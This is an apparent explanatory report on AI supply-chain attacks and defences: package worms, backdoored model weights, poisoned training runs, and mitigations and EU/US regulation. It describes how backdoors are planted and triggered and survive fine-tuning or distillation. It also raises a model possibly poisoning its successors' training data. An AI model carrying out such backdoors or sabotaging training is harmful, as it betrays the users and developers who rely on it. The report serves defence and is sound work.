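| Spread | Happened | Laboratory | Laboratory, in small models |
| First visible sign | Happened | Conjecture | Conjecture |
| Harm | Theft happened; mass sabotage is conjecture | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| Recovery | Happened | Conjecture | Conjecture |

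### A worm in AI packages

The attacker starts with a stolen publishing token for a package as widely used as LiteLLM. The malicious release collects credentials, as both LiteLLM attacks did, and uses any publishing rights it finds to add itself to other packages, as Shai-Hulud did on npm. These techniques already exist, but combining automatic spread with a starting package that thousands of build servers install every hour would be new.

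How far the worm gets depends on a race with the people removing it. Suppose each infected package leads to r more infected packages before somebody takes it down. After n rounds the total is

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ

Suppose an outbreak starts with one package and each infected package infects r others on average. If r is 2, eight rounds produce 511 infected packages, about as many as the first Shai-Hulud outbreak. If r is 0.5, the expected total never reaches two. Defenders can therefore end an outbreak by bringing r below 1, even if they don't prevent every infection.

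The first visible sign would probably be a crashed machine or a release that its maintainers did not recognise. In March, PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 72 minutes later. For Telnyx, a less popular package, the time from upload to quarantine was 3 hours 42 minutes, even though reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine automatically. A worm that needs only a few minutes per round could complete many rounds in that time.

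The immediate harm would be large-scale theft of model providers' keys, cloud logins and source code. Companies know how to recover from this, but it is a lot of work. After the October attack, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of. It assumed that the attacker had copied all its keys, so it began revoking them, as Jensen and Wang describe. After a worm, thousands of organisations would have to do something similar in the same week, and any that missed a key would remain open to attack, as LiteLLM was after May.

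### An altered base model

In this scenario, an attacker replaces the weights of a popular open model with a backdoored copy under the original publisher's name. No such attack on a widely used model is publicly known, but attackers have had the opportunity. In 2023 the security company Lasso searched public code for Hugging Face tokens and found more than 1,500 that still worked. Some gave write access to the accounts behind three well-known model families, Llama 2, BLOOM and Pythia.

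Making the altered copy is the easier part of the attack. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), the French company Mithril Security edited one fact in the open model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The edited model did almost as well as the original on a standard benchmark. Mithril then uploaded it under a misspelt version of the original publisher's name.

The altered model would spread more slowly than a malicious package, because companies that already have the weights would keep their clean copies and only new downloads would be affected. But it could still be downloaded as many times if it stayed available for longer. A model with a million downloads a month would be downloaded about 230,000 times in a week, nearly twice as many times as the malicious LiteLLM versions were in March.

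Other developers would then quantize the altered weights, merge them with other models and fine-tune them. Alibaba reported in April 2025 that people had made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family, although these came from many base models. Whether the backdoor survives in such derivatives depends on the behaviour it causes. Clean fine-tuning removed most of a planted company bias, but it did not remove the planted behaviour of running an attacker's commands.

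The first visible sign could be a hash that doesn't match the publisher's record, and a publisher who checks regularly might find it within a day. Users would be less likely to notice, because few check where a model came from. If nobody compared hashes, the backdoor would be found only if a scanner recovered its trigger or somebody caught it in use.

The harm from each copy would depend on what it has permission to do. The same backdoor might make a company chatbot give a wrong answer about parental leave and make a coding agent run an attacker's script. The publisher could restore the original file in minutes, but that would not repair the models derived from it. Their makers would have to start again from clean weights, and nobody would have a full list of whom to warn.

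### Tampering with a major developer's training

The slowest route is to tamper with the training of a model that many products share. An outsider could plant documents on the web and wait for the developer to collect them. This looks difficult at present, because harmful agent behaviour seems to need far more than the 250 documents that were enough to make models write gibberish. An intruder or a dishonest employee would have a better chance, because they could add as many examples as needed to the fine-tuning data and delete them afterwards.

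There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a major developer, but intruders have had enough time inside related organisations to try something similar. The attacker in October had owner's rights over LiteLLM's repositories for 11 days before publishing the malicious release.

If the developer offers the model over an API, the backdoor would reach all customers on the day of release, even if they install nothing. It might also spread to other companies' models through distillation, as hidden preferences did in *Phantom Transfer*.

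A large-scale compromise might never be noticed. People usually discover silent attacks on conventional software when the attackers use their access. The security company FireEye, itself a victim of the SolarWinds attack, began the investigation that exposed the attack after somebody registered an unfamiliar device for an employee's login. A backdoor in a model leaves no such trace, and a single strange answer looks like an ordinary mistake. By the time anybody became suspicious, the developer might already have replaced the model for commercial reasons and trained its successor on some of the same data.

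The attacker's gain would depend on the trigger. A rare string known only to the attacker would suit spying on a few targets. A trigger that ordinary users type without knowing it, such as the folder path that Hu and colleagues used, could affect many more people but would be more likely to attract attention.

To recover, the developer would first have to identify the poisoned data. It could then restore an older model that was not trained on that data, or repeat the affected stage of training without it. Repeating fine-tuning might take weeks, and repeating pretraining might take months. Customers could do little except wait or switch to another provider.

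### NotPetya and the cost of sabotage

NotPetya, which began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, is the best measure of the damage an attack through a software update can do. The attackers, whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence, had taken over the update servers of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program with about 400,000 customers. The malware then spread through company networks by itself, using stolen passwords and a leaked American hacking tool. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid.

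*The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports a White House estimate that the NotPetya attack caused more than $10 billion in damage. The pharmaceutical company Merck lost about $870 million, FedEx about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. It could restore the system that controlled its network only because a power cut in Ghana had kept one copy offline during the attack.

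In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) found that the fall in profits among customers of the companies whose computers failed was about four times as large as the fall among the companies themselves.

NotPetya was so expensive because its makers chose to destroy data and because it could move from one office computer to the next across an entire company. M.E.Doc, the program it spread through, was not obviously more important than LiteLLM. The LiteLLM malware also had enough access to delete a great deal, but its operators used that access to copy keys. A destructive version would hit different machines, mostly build servers and developers' computers, which companies can often replace within a day from stored configurations. The greater danger would be attackers using the stolen cloud logins to delete databases and backups. NotPetya's $10 billion in damage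 is a reasonable indication of how much a destructive worm could cost, but not of how likely one is.

### Reasons to expect less damage

Computers that run AI use different software and models, which limits how far a single compromise can spread. More than half of LiteLLM installations were for an older version when the March malware appeared. Companies also use models from rival developers, in different sizes and formats, and no single set of weights underlies most of the world's AI products. Variety offers less protection when a package is a dependency of other packages. Hnyk identified 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious version, so a company could carefully choose the packages it installed directly and still receive the malware through one of them.

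Defenders have also found noisy attacks quickly. PyPI stopped both LiteLLM attacks within three hours, and Hugging Face disabled the ARTEX agent's models on the day they appeared. This was partly luck. Trend Micro quotes a view that nobody would have noticed the March malware if its code had been better. The record also includes only attacks that somebody found, so it provides almost no evidence of how long a well-made backdoor in a model's weights would go unnoticed.

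The argument from criminals' motives is the most convincing of these. Thieves need their victims' systems to keep working, and a destructive attack brings a lot of police attention but no income. In October the attacker mainly targeted keys to AI models, which are easy to use or resell. But this argument only covers criminals. The US government attributed both SolarWinds and NotPetya to Russian intelligence services, which wanted information from the first and disruption from the second. A hidden backdoor in a widely used model would serve either purpose.

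AI is making attacks cheaper, which weakens some of this reassurance. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

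Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions in the July intrusion failed, Forlini reports, but each failure took little effort and a few successes were enough. A human team would have given up on many of those attempts. Being able to persist with so little effort matters most for the worm, because an attacker has to keep trying many projects until a forgotten key turns up. It may eventually matter for patient operations as well. An AI agent could try to win the trust of hundreds of projects at once, as Jia Tan did with one, XZ Utils, though nobody is known to have done so.

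On this evidence, a fast credential-stealing worm is by far the most likely of the three, because it needs no new technique and its cost is falling. The centre's judgement about good practice is most reassuring for this kind of attack, since the March and October attacks both depended on ordinary mistakes with keys and permissions. The judgement is less reassuring about altered weights because it describes only attacks the centre had seen, which would not include a backdoored model that nobody has yet triggered.

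## Preventing and containing a large-scale compromise

Ordinary controls on keys and permissions can do a lot against a worm in AI packages. An altered base model or a poisoned training run needs other measures as well, because the harm is in the weights and replacing keys doesn't remove it.

| Stage | Worm in AI packages | Altered base model | Poisoned training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Short-lived publishing credentials, narrow permissions | The same controls on the publisher's registry account | Two people for every data change |
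| Spread | Waiting periods, pinning by hash | Internal mirrors of approved files | Limits on what the model's output can trigger |
| Detection | Automated scanning of new releases | Comparing the published hash with the publisher's record | Comparing the data used with a signed log |
| Recovery | Cleaning machines and replacing keys | Returning to a stored copy, recalling derivatives | Retraining from a clean checkpoint |

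Imperfect controls can together stop a worm, because it dies out if each infected package infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose that average would normally be two. If 40% of the projects that might install the worm wait until the registry has removed it, and 30% of the rest have no credentials that can publish a package without human involvement, the average falls to 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.84. Either measure alone would leave the average above one. This calculation assumes that projects taking these precautions are spread evenly across the registry, and a worm could still spread among groups of projects where few do.

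An altered base model reaches a company only when somebody downloads it, so the company can protect itself by controlling which downloads it allows. Customers who use a model through an API can't do this, so if somebody has poisoned the model's training, nearly all the prevention is up to the developer.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or dependency cooldown, makes a package manager ignore any version published in, for example, the last seven days. By then the registry has usually removed a malicious version. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a review by the security engineer William Woodruff, which found that eight of ten supply chain attacks had a window of opportunity of less than a week. Because the review covers only ten attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is wide, from about half to 94%. The review also could include only attacks that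 somebody had discovered.

Waiting one day before installing new releases would have kept both malicious LiteLLM releases off a user's machine, because PyPI stopped each within three hours. The setting that enforces such a wait is also free. The JavaScript package managers pnpm and Yarn introduced it in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*). In March, Python's standard installer, pip, accepted only a fixed cutoff date, so users needed a scheduled job to keep moving the date forward.

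Attackers can get around a minimum-age rule by altering an existing release. In the Trivy attack, they redirected existing version tags, and a check on the version's age might have missed the change. Another method is to add a new file to an old PyPI release, but Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old.

Woodruff calls waiting periods free, easy and very effective, but the blogger insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, agrees only that they are easy. Two objections deserve an answer: that waiting delays security fixes, and that it works only if somebody else installs the release first.

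Delaying updates can have serious consequences. Datadog notes that waiting gives no protection against accidental vulnerabilities, which are often in versions that have been out for a long time. In September Shriki reported that hundreds of public LiteLLM gateways accepted a made-up login token, a flaw too serious to leave open for a week. Shriki and a colleague found it with the help of Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and attackers can use similar tools to find flaws. Attackers can also use these tools to study published fixes, which is why LiteLLM (2026) sends fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities to a private registry first.

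Companies can exempt security fixes from the waiting period, but the exemption has to be narrow. pnpm lets users exempt packages they trust. Anyone who had exempted LiteLLM by name would have been exposed to both malicious releases, and the October one appeared in a week when LiteLLM was deliberately publishing fixes more often. It is safer to exempt one version at a time, after someone has found the advisory that names it and compared the package with its public source.

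The other objection is that if everybody waited a week to install new releases, malware might be discovered a week later. The March attack supports this, since it came to light when a developer installed the malware and his computer froze. The usual reply is that automated scanners examine new releases whether or not anyone installs them. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* proposes automatically quarantining suspicious releases until they seem safe, a service that Sonatype sells. Datadog, which offers a free scanner called GuardDog, concedes that these tools detect malware only if somebody has written a rule for the signs it shows.

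AI may close some of that gap. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* describes how the engineer who raised the alarm in March went from a frozen laptop to a full malware analysis and a public warning in one conversation with Claude Code. A scanning service could install every new release on an isolated machine and have a model investigate it in the same way, so that no real user has to be the first to install it. This seems a good defense against malware that acts immediately, but a weaker one against patient attackers. The SolarWinds malware stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, and the XZ Utils backdoor was public for about five weeks before anyone discovered it. Waiting a few days before installing a release is still worthwhile because it takes so little effort, but it mainly stops attacks that other people discover quickly.

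### Pinning by hash

A project that pins by hash lists the hash of every file it installs, and the package manager won't install any file that doesn't match. This is stricter than pinning a version number, which may later refer to a different file. Container images can be pinned by digest, the image's hash, which always identifies the same image even if a label such as "latest" is moved to a new one.

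In March, pinning protected LiteLLM's official container image and at least half of all installations. Pinning stops helping once somebody upgrades, so it works best with a waiting period.

Users may have become more careful after March. Martin reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October release, or about 470 a minute, compared with 780 a minute in March. At the March rates, there would have been 81,000 to 106,000 downloads. More users pinning versions and waiting to update could explain the drop, but so could a different counting method or fewer installations overall.

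### Publishing credentials, permissions and approvals

PyPI's Trusted Publishing replaces a permanent token with one that expires after 15 minutes. According to Akamai, Telnyx adopted it after its own compromise. Such a token would have expired by the time the LiteLLM attackers uploaded their malware, five days after the Trivy compromise. However, the altered Trivy scanner ran in the same environment as the publishing step, so it might have been able to request a new token and use it immediately. Projects that use short-lived credentials therefore also need a separate environment for publishing. LiteLLM had both by October, but the attacker used the genuine pipeline.

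Narrow permissions would have stopped both attacks, since the scanner in March did not need publishing keys and the agents in October did not need an owner's token. A token limited to proposing code changes, without the right to edit automated jobs, would have let the attacker suggest a malicious change but not collect other people's tokens or switch off the repository's rules. One principle behind the pipeline LiteLLM built after March was to "limit what each package can access", but the company did not apply it to its agent platform.

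The damage also depended on the users' own permissions. Cornelißen explains that on cloud servers, the October malware also requested the login that the cloud provider issues to the server itself. A thief who gets that login can read only one database if its permissions stop there, but can control the whole account if it has administrator rights.

An approval bound to a physical device uses a key that cannot leave the device, so a thief with stolen tokens cannot approve from elsewhere. LiteLLM relaxed this safeguard days before the October attack, though anyone with the owner's token could have removed it anyway. The safeguard would be much stronger if the package registry enforced it, because control of a GitHub account would no longer be enough to turn it off.

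### Limits on outgoing connections

A company can allow a server to contact only the addresses on an approved list. This suits a gateway well because it normally needs to reach only a few model providers and its own database. In March and again in October, the malware sent stolen data to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's. An approved list would have blocked both addresses, while a list of known malicious addresses would probably have missed them because they were new. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) also describes malware that could load further code from outside, which the same restriction should have prevented.

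Restricting which sites a server can contact limits the harm from malware but doesn't remove it. Attackers can still hide stolen data in traffic to a site the company has to allow. Shai-Hulud used GitHub for this, and the ARTEX agent used Hugging Face. Build servers are harder to restrict than gateways because they contact many more sites.

| Control | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|
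| Waiting period of a day, set by users | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it |
| Pinning by hash, by users | Stopped it where in use | Would have stopped it for anyone not upgrading |
| Pinning the scanner, by LiteLLM | Would have stopped it | In place for build dependencies, but no help |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would have stopped the later upload | In place and failed |
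| Narrow permissions | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it |
| Approval on a physical device | No effect on a direct upload | Relaxed that week, and the owner's token could have removed it |
| Approved list of outgoing connections | Would have limited the theft | Would have limited the theft |

LiteLLM was responsible for most of the controls that failed in October, but its users controlled most of those that would have worked. A company therefore should not rely on its suppliers' security measures when it can set a waiting period itself in a few minutes.

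### Handling downloaded models

An internal mirror is a company's own store of approved files. Staff download a model once, check it, record its hash and copy it to the mirror, and production servers load models only from there. If an attacker later alters the public version, the company keeps running the old one. For example, a copy of the Mir2k models mirrored before 26 November would not have received the malicious template.

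Separate distribution had a similar benefit in October. LiteLLM reported that customers on its private enterprise release were unaffected. A mirror that automatically copies the newest version of everything doesn't provide this protection. Anyone who can write to the mirror can also reach every server in the company, so changes to it need the same two-person approval as changes to a release pipeline.

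Ten versions of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at the usual precision, which costs around $30 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Staff time for approving each model will cost far more.

Before a file reaches the mirror, the company should load it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection and no credentials for malicious code to steal. Staff can convert a pickle file to safetensors there, or rebuild a GGUF file with Düzgün's tool, and keep only the new copy, but a learned backdoor survives both steps.

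The sandbox has to be strict. Hugging Face processed datasets on a worker machine, but in July the intruders took control of the underlying server from that worker and found cloud and cluster credentials on it. Hugging Face has since tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters.

### Limiting and comparing what models do

Scanners can't rule out a backdoor, so a company should limit what the model could do if it had one. It is safest to have ordinary software enforce those limits, because a backdoored model may ignore instructions in its prompt.

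The shopping agent that leaked card details in the tests by Fogel and colleagues could have leaked much less if it had held only a single-use payment code for one shop, with a fixed maximum amount. A human reviewer might have noticed the script that the researchers' coding agent added to a web application. But confirmations take time, and people who have to approve hundreds of harmless actions a day soon stop reading the requests, so it makes sense to reserve confirmations for payments, deletions, new permissions and published code.

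For decisions with high stakes, a company can ask two models from different developers and send disagreements to a person. This works best when the answer is a choice, such as whether to approve a payment, because two honest models will word a longer answer differently. If each model has a probability q of being compromised, and c is the probability that something compromises both at once, then

P(both compromised) = c + (1 − c) × q²

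If two models each have a 1% chance of being compromised, and nothing can compromise both at once, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01%. Adding a common cause with a probability of only 0.1% raises that to 0.11%, eleven times as much. Independence therefore matters more than the number of models. Two fine-tunes of one base model share its backdoors, and *Phantom Transfer* showed that distillation can carry a hidden preference from one model family to another. If both models sit behind the same gateway, an attacker who controls it can change both answers.

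Having two models make each decision and comparing their answers at least doubles the running cost, and staff have to settle the disagreements. If two uncompromised models disagree on 5% of 1,000 daily decisions, staff have 50 cases a day to review. That may be reasonable for large payments but not for questions about employee leave.

### Protecting a training run

An insider or intruder could plant examples in the fine-tuning data. Controlling who can change the data is a more promising defence than reading it, which is an unreliable way to catch planted examples. A reviewer who reads 500 of 100,000 examples has a 71% chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned ones, but would also have to recognise it. Filters have failed to do that even when given an exact description of what to look for.

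Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive change alone. In a training run it could work like this:

1. An engineer proposes a change to the dataset and signs it with a personal key.
2. A second person, who did not prepare the change, reviews its source and purpose and also signs.
3. The system records both signatures and the hash of the new dataset in a log that neither person can edit.
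4. The training program computes the hash of the data it is about to use and refuses to start if the log has no approved entry for it.
5. Saved checkpoints record which data the model had seen by then.

An intruder could no longer quietly add examples and remove them afterwards, because the unapproved dataset would not load. The people who run the training cluster must not control the log, or they could rewrite it. Two employees working together can still defeat the scheme, and so can one who submits poisoned data disguised well enough that the reviewer approves it. But in the second case, the log would show who proposed the data and which checkpoints predate it.

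Leading developers have published more about preventing theft of their weights than about protecting training data. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights, stricter change management, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also concentrates its security measures on theft. Two-person authorisation and change management would also help against poisoning, but limits on outgoing data would not, because a poisoner only needs to put data in.

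Insiders remain a weak point. Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights, although they are the people best placed to tamper with training. The company has also begun to treat its models as possible insiders. In its 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it considers whether the model might poison the training data of later models. AI agents that prepare data should therefore go through the same approvals as employees and have narrow permissions, which LiteLLM's agents lacked. None of these developers has published a measurement of how much such controls reduce the risk of poisoning.

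### Recalling a bad model or package

A recall starts with stopping downloads and publishing the bad file's hash so that anyone can check their copies. The next step is to find everything made from it. A registry can search the tags that name a model's base, but publishers often omit them. It can also compare weights, since a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. *On the Origin of Llamas* (Horwitz et al., 2024) used such similarities to reconstruct family trees of models without any records. Comparing weights cannot find models distilled from the bad one, because they learned from its answers and share none of its weights.

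Removing a file from one registry leaves copies elsewhere, as happened with a timdedid model that remained in Ollama's library. A registry that keeps download records could warn registered users directly, but it would miss people who got the model from a colleague or an internal mirror.

Build logs have worked better than people's memory for finding out who installed a malicious package. After the March attack on LiteLLM, volunteers wrote scripts that searched GitHub and GitLab build logs for the two malicious versions. LiteLLM also compared every earlier release from 1.78.0 onwards with its source code and published a list of the clean ones, so users knew which versions they could safely return to.

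Victims then have to clean the machine before they replace its keys, or the malware may steal the new ones. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* advises deleting the malicious files before installing version 1.106.2. Installing a good version over the bad one is not enough. Victims need to act quickly, because the October attacker was testing stolen cloud logins less than three hours after PyPI froze the release. They should first replace keys that can publish software or administer a cloud account, since an attacker can use those to spread the attack. They must also confirm that each old key no longer works, which LiteLLM failed to do in May.

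A developer with a poisoned model must decide whether to retrain it. Let C be the cost of retraining, H the harm if somebody uses the backdoor, and p the probability of that happening after cheaper measures, such as further fine-tuning and tighter limits on tools. Retraining is worthwhile if

p × H > C

Suppose the probability p is 2% and the harm H is $100 million, so the expected harm is $2 million. Repeating a fine-tuning stage for $1 million would make sense, but repeating a $100 million pretraining run would not. These figures are illustrative, and p would be very hard to estimate for a trigger nobody has found. The developer pays the full cost of retraining, C, while its customers suffer most of H, so it may decide against retraining even when retraining would be better overall.

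Clean checkpoints lower C. If poison entered on day 60 of a 90-day run and the developer has a checkpoint from day 59, it repeats 31 days instead of all 90. The developer needs the data log to know which checkpoint is clean. It should also keep some copies offline, where an intruder cannot alter them.

### Sharing information about incidents

Companies already share a lot of information about malicious packages. PyPI issued a public advisory for the March attack, and two days after the October malware appeared, Microsoft published ways to detect it. MITRE, a research organisation, has run a scheme since 2024 that lets companies report incidents involving AI systems more generally without being named in public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. These arrangements are voluntary,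 although some laws also require reports.

When sharing is voluntary, some attacks can go undisclosed and the extent of others can take months to emerge. Willison links to a report by Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx that OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack in May on RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language. The extent of the March LiteLLM campaign took almost five months to emerge. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) explains that CloudSEK pieced it together from stolen data the attackers had left in public, and that victims had been unable to work out their own exposure. During those months, the attackers could have used any stolen key that nobody had replaced.

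Hugging Face's experience in July suggests two inexpensive preparations. The company improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. It also advises others to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that runs on their own machines, in case commercial models refuse to help.

### What to do first

The best order depends on what an organisation controls and how many others rely on it. A small team can do little about a supplier's pipeline but can turn on a waiting period in an afternoon. A registry or a frontier developer can protect people who take no precautions.

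| Priority | Small team | Large company | Registry | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pin by hash and wait a few days before upgrading | Narrow the permissions of gateways, build servers and agents | Protect its own write access and scan new uploads | Narrow the permissions of staff and agents in training |
| 2 | Give each tool its own key, with a spending limit | Restrict outgoing connections | Replace permanent publishing tokens, starting with popular packages | Require two people and a signed log for data changes |
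| 3 | Use safe model formats and leave custom loading code off | Run an internal mirror for packages and models | Check the most downloaded models against their publishers' hashes | Keep clean checkpoints offline |
| 4 | Keep a list of every key and how to revoke it | Practise replacing all keys in a day | Trace derivatives and warn downloaders | Plan how to recall a model and notify customers |

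Permissions come first for the large company because they would have stopped both LiteLLM attacks at the source and they limit what any compromised component can do, including a model with an undetected backdoor. Comparing answers from independent models comes after all four of the company's measures, except where a single wrong answer could release a large payment or shut down something important. For the frontier developer, permissions come before the data log because an intruder with administrator rights could switch off the log, as LiteLLM's attacker did with the repository rules. A small team with only an hour should use it to set up the waiting period and revoke any key that has ever appeared in a public file.

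## Which security requirements are binding today

Few laws require the precautions described so far. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but it has postponed many of the ones that explicitly mention attacks on AI supply chains. The United States has dropped its government-wide security requirement for software suppliers, although it can still exclude a supplier it distrusts.

### The EU's AI Act

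Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess credit. Unusually for a law, it names supply chain attacks. The text quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires measures, "where appropriate", against manipulation of the training data or of "pre-trained components used in training". A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model to screen job applicants would have to consider whether somebody had tampered with that model. The company chatbot probably isn't high-risk while it only answers questions about leave, but it could be if the company used it to evaluate staff.

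Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a few days before the deadline. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. These standards would supply much of the test that Article 15 lacks. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. European standards bodies have a draft on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, but were still working on the AI standards when the EU approved the delay.

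Even a finished standard could only test how a developer worked, since nobody can show that a model has no backdoor. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that a model's outputs can change because of an attack or for innocent reasons. Article 15 of the Act covers both, so an inspector might still be able to establish a breach without knowing whether bad training data came from an attack or a mistake. National authorities will be able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

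Article 55 of the same Act already binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the July amendment did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

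Article 55 sets a requirement that can be inspected and enforced, but the test for meeting it is vague because the law does not define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice gives more detail to the developers who sign it. Like those developers' own policies, it focuses on preventing the theft of model weights.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices generally, so it applies to much of the software around a model. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents affecting a product's security. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem (TechInformed, *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*), a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later.

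According to TechTarget, severe incidents include the introduction of malicious code into a product. Both LiteLLM attacks fit this description, but only the October one happened after the duty began. LiteLLM gives its software away but also sells an enterprise version. If it offers that version in the EU, it probably counts as a manufacturer and would have had until the next day to send the first warning.

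Until September, companies mostly decided for themselves how to disclose vulnerabilities (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). The new CRA reporting duty also covers products that were already on sale and products the manufacturer no longer supports. But manufacturers only have to report problems they know about, and according to *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they don't have to search their old products for them.

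The reporting duty is easy to test, because an authority can compare the dates. Its weakness for now is that the Act's fines, of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, appear to apply only from 11 December 2027, along with the main duties. The Act's timetable brings forward only the reporting article and the rules on certification bodies, not the article on fines.

From that date, manufacturers will have to design products securely and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. They will also have to draw up a bill of materials, as noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* points out, but it only has to list top-level dependencies. A product built on CrewAI could therefore list CrewAI and omit LiteLLM, which some people received through CrewAI in March without choosing it.

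The Act treats open-source software according to who supplies it and why:

- Software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so a volunteer who maintains a free package has no duties as a manufacturer.
- A company that puts the same package in a commercial product must check it with due diligence.
- Foundations and similar organisations that support open-source software for commercial use are "stewards". They have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy, and authorities cannot fine them.

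TechTarget includes stewards among those who have had to report since September. The Act's timetable suggests their duty starts later, because the article that extends reporting to stewards is not among those that take effect early.

The Act applies less clearly to models than to packages. It defines software as computer code, which clearly covers a gateway or a loading script but may not cover a file of weights published on its own. A commercial program that contains a model is easier to classify, because the Act covers the product as a whole. A model that customers reach only through an API is usually a service and outside the Act, unless a product needs it to work.

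The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July, with sections on open-source software and remote processing. The guidance is non-binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to follow it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). A high-risk AI system that meets the Act's essential requirements will generally also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

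### Liability and duties on buyers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive relies on lawsuits instead of inspections. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless. Courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account when they decide whether a product is defective. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced if a hacker contributed to the harm.

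The directive could help somebody injured by a backdoored model. It would be very hard for the victim to prove the defect from the model's weights, but a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for harm such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. If the LiteLLM malware stole a company's cloud keys, the company could not use the directive to recover its losses.

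Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires buyers to manage security risks from their direct suppliers. It applies to many medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. National authorities can inspect and fine these organisations under the laws that implement the directive. The requirement covers risks from AI suppliers, but the directive does not specify how to check a model.

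### The rise and fall of American supplier attestations

The US government's main attempt to regulate software supply chains followed the SolarWinds attack, whose victims included federal agencies. In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which used the government's buying power to demand better security. NIST then set out secure development practices, and in 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to get a signed statement from each software supplier that it followed those practices.

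The standard form for these attestations covered practices including separate build environments, multi-factor login and tracking the provenance of third-party code. The requirement had force because a supplier that refused could lose sales, and knowingly lying to the government is a crime. But the government usually relied on the supplier's own word. Biden later ordered officials to write the attestations into federal procurement rules, but the Trump administration retracted that plan (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026).

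OMB withdrew the general requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, its director, Vought (2026), wrote that there was no "universal" method of assuring security and left the choice to the head of each agency. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), OMB also objected that the old rules diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and ignored insecure hardware. The objection about hardware supports adding a hardware requirement but does not justify dropping the software one.

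Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) explains that agencies must still keep complete inventories of their software and hardware but can choose whether to keep using the attestation form. A supplier may therefore face the old attestation requirement from one agency and not from another.

Even at its strongest, the requirement did little to protect trained models. The form covered how companies develop software and had no questions about poisoned training data or altered weights. In 2024, NIST published a companion profile for AI developers that recommends checking training data for poisoning and protecting weights from tampering. In December 2025, it released a preliminary draft of a broader cybersecurity profile for AI. Both are voluntary unless a contract requires them.

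### Defence contracts, state laws and federal bills

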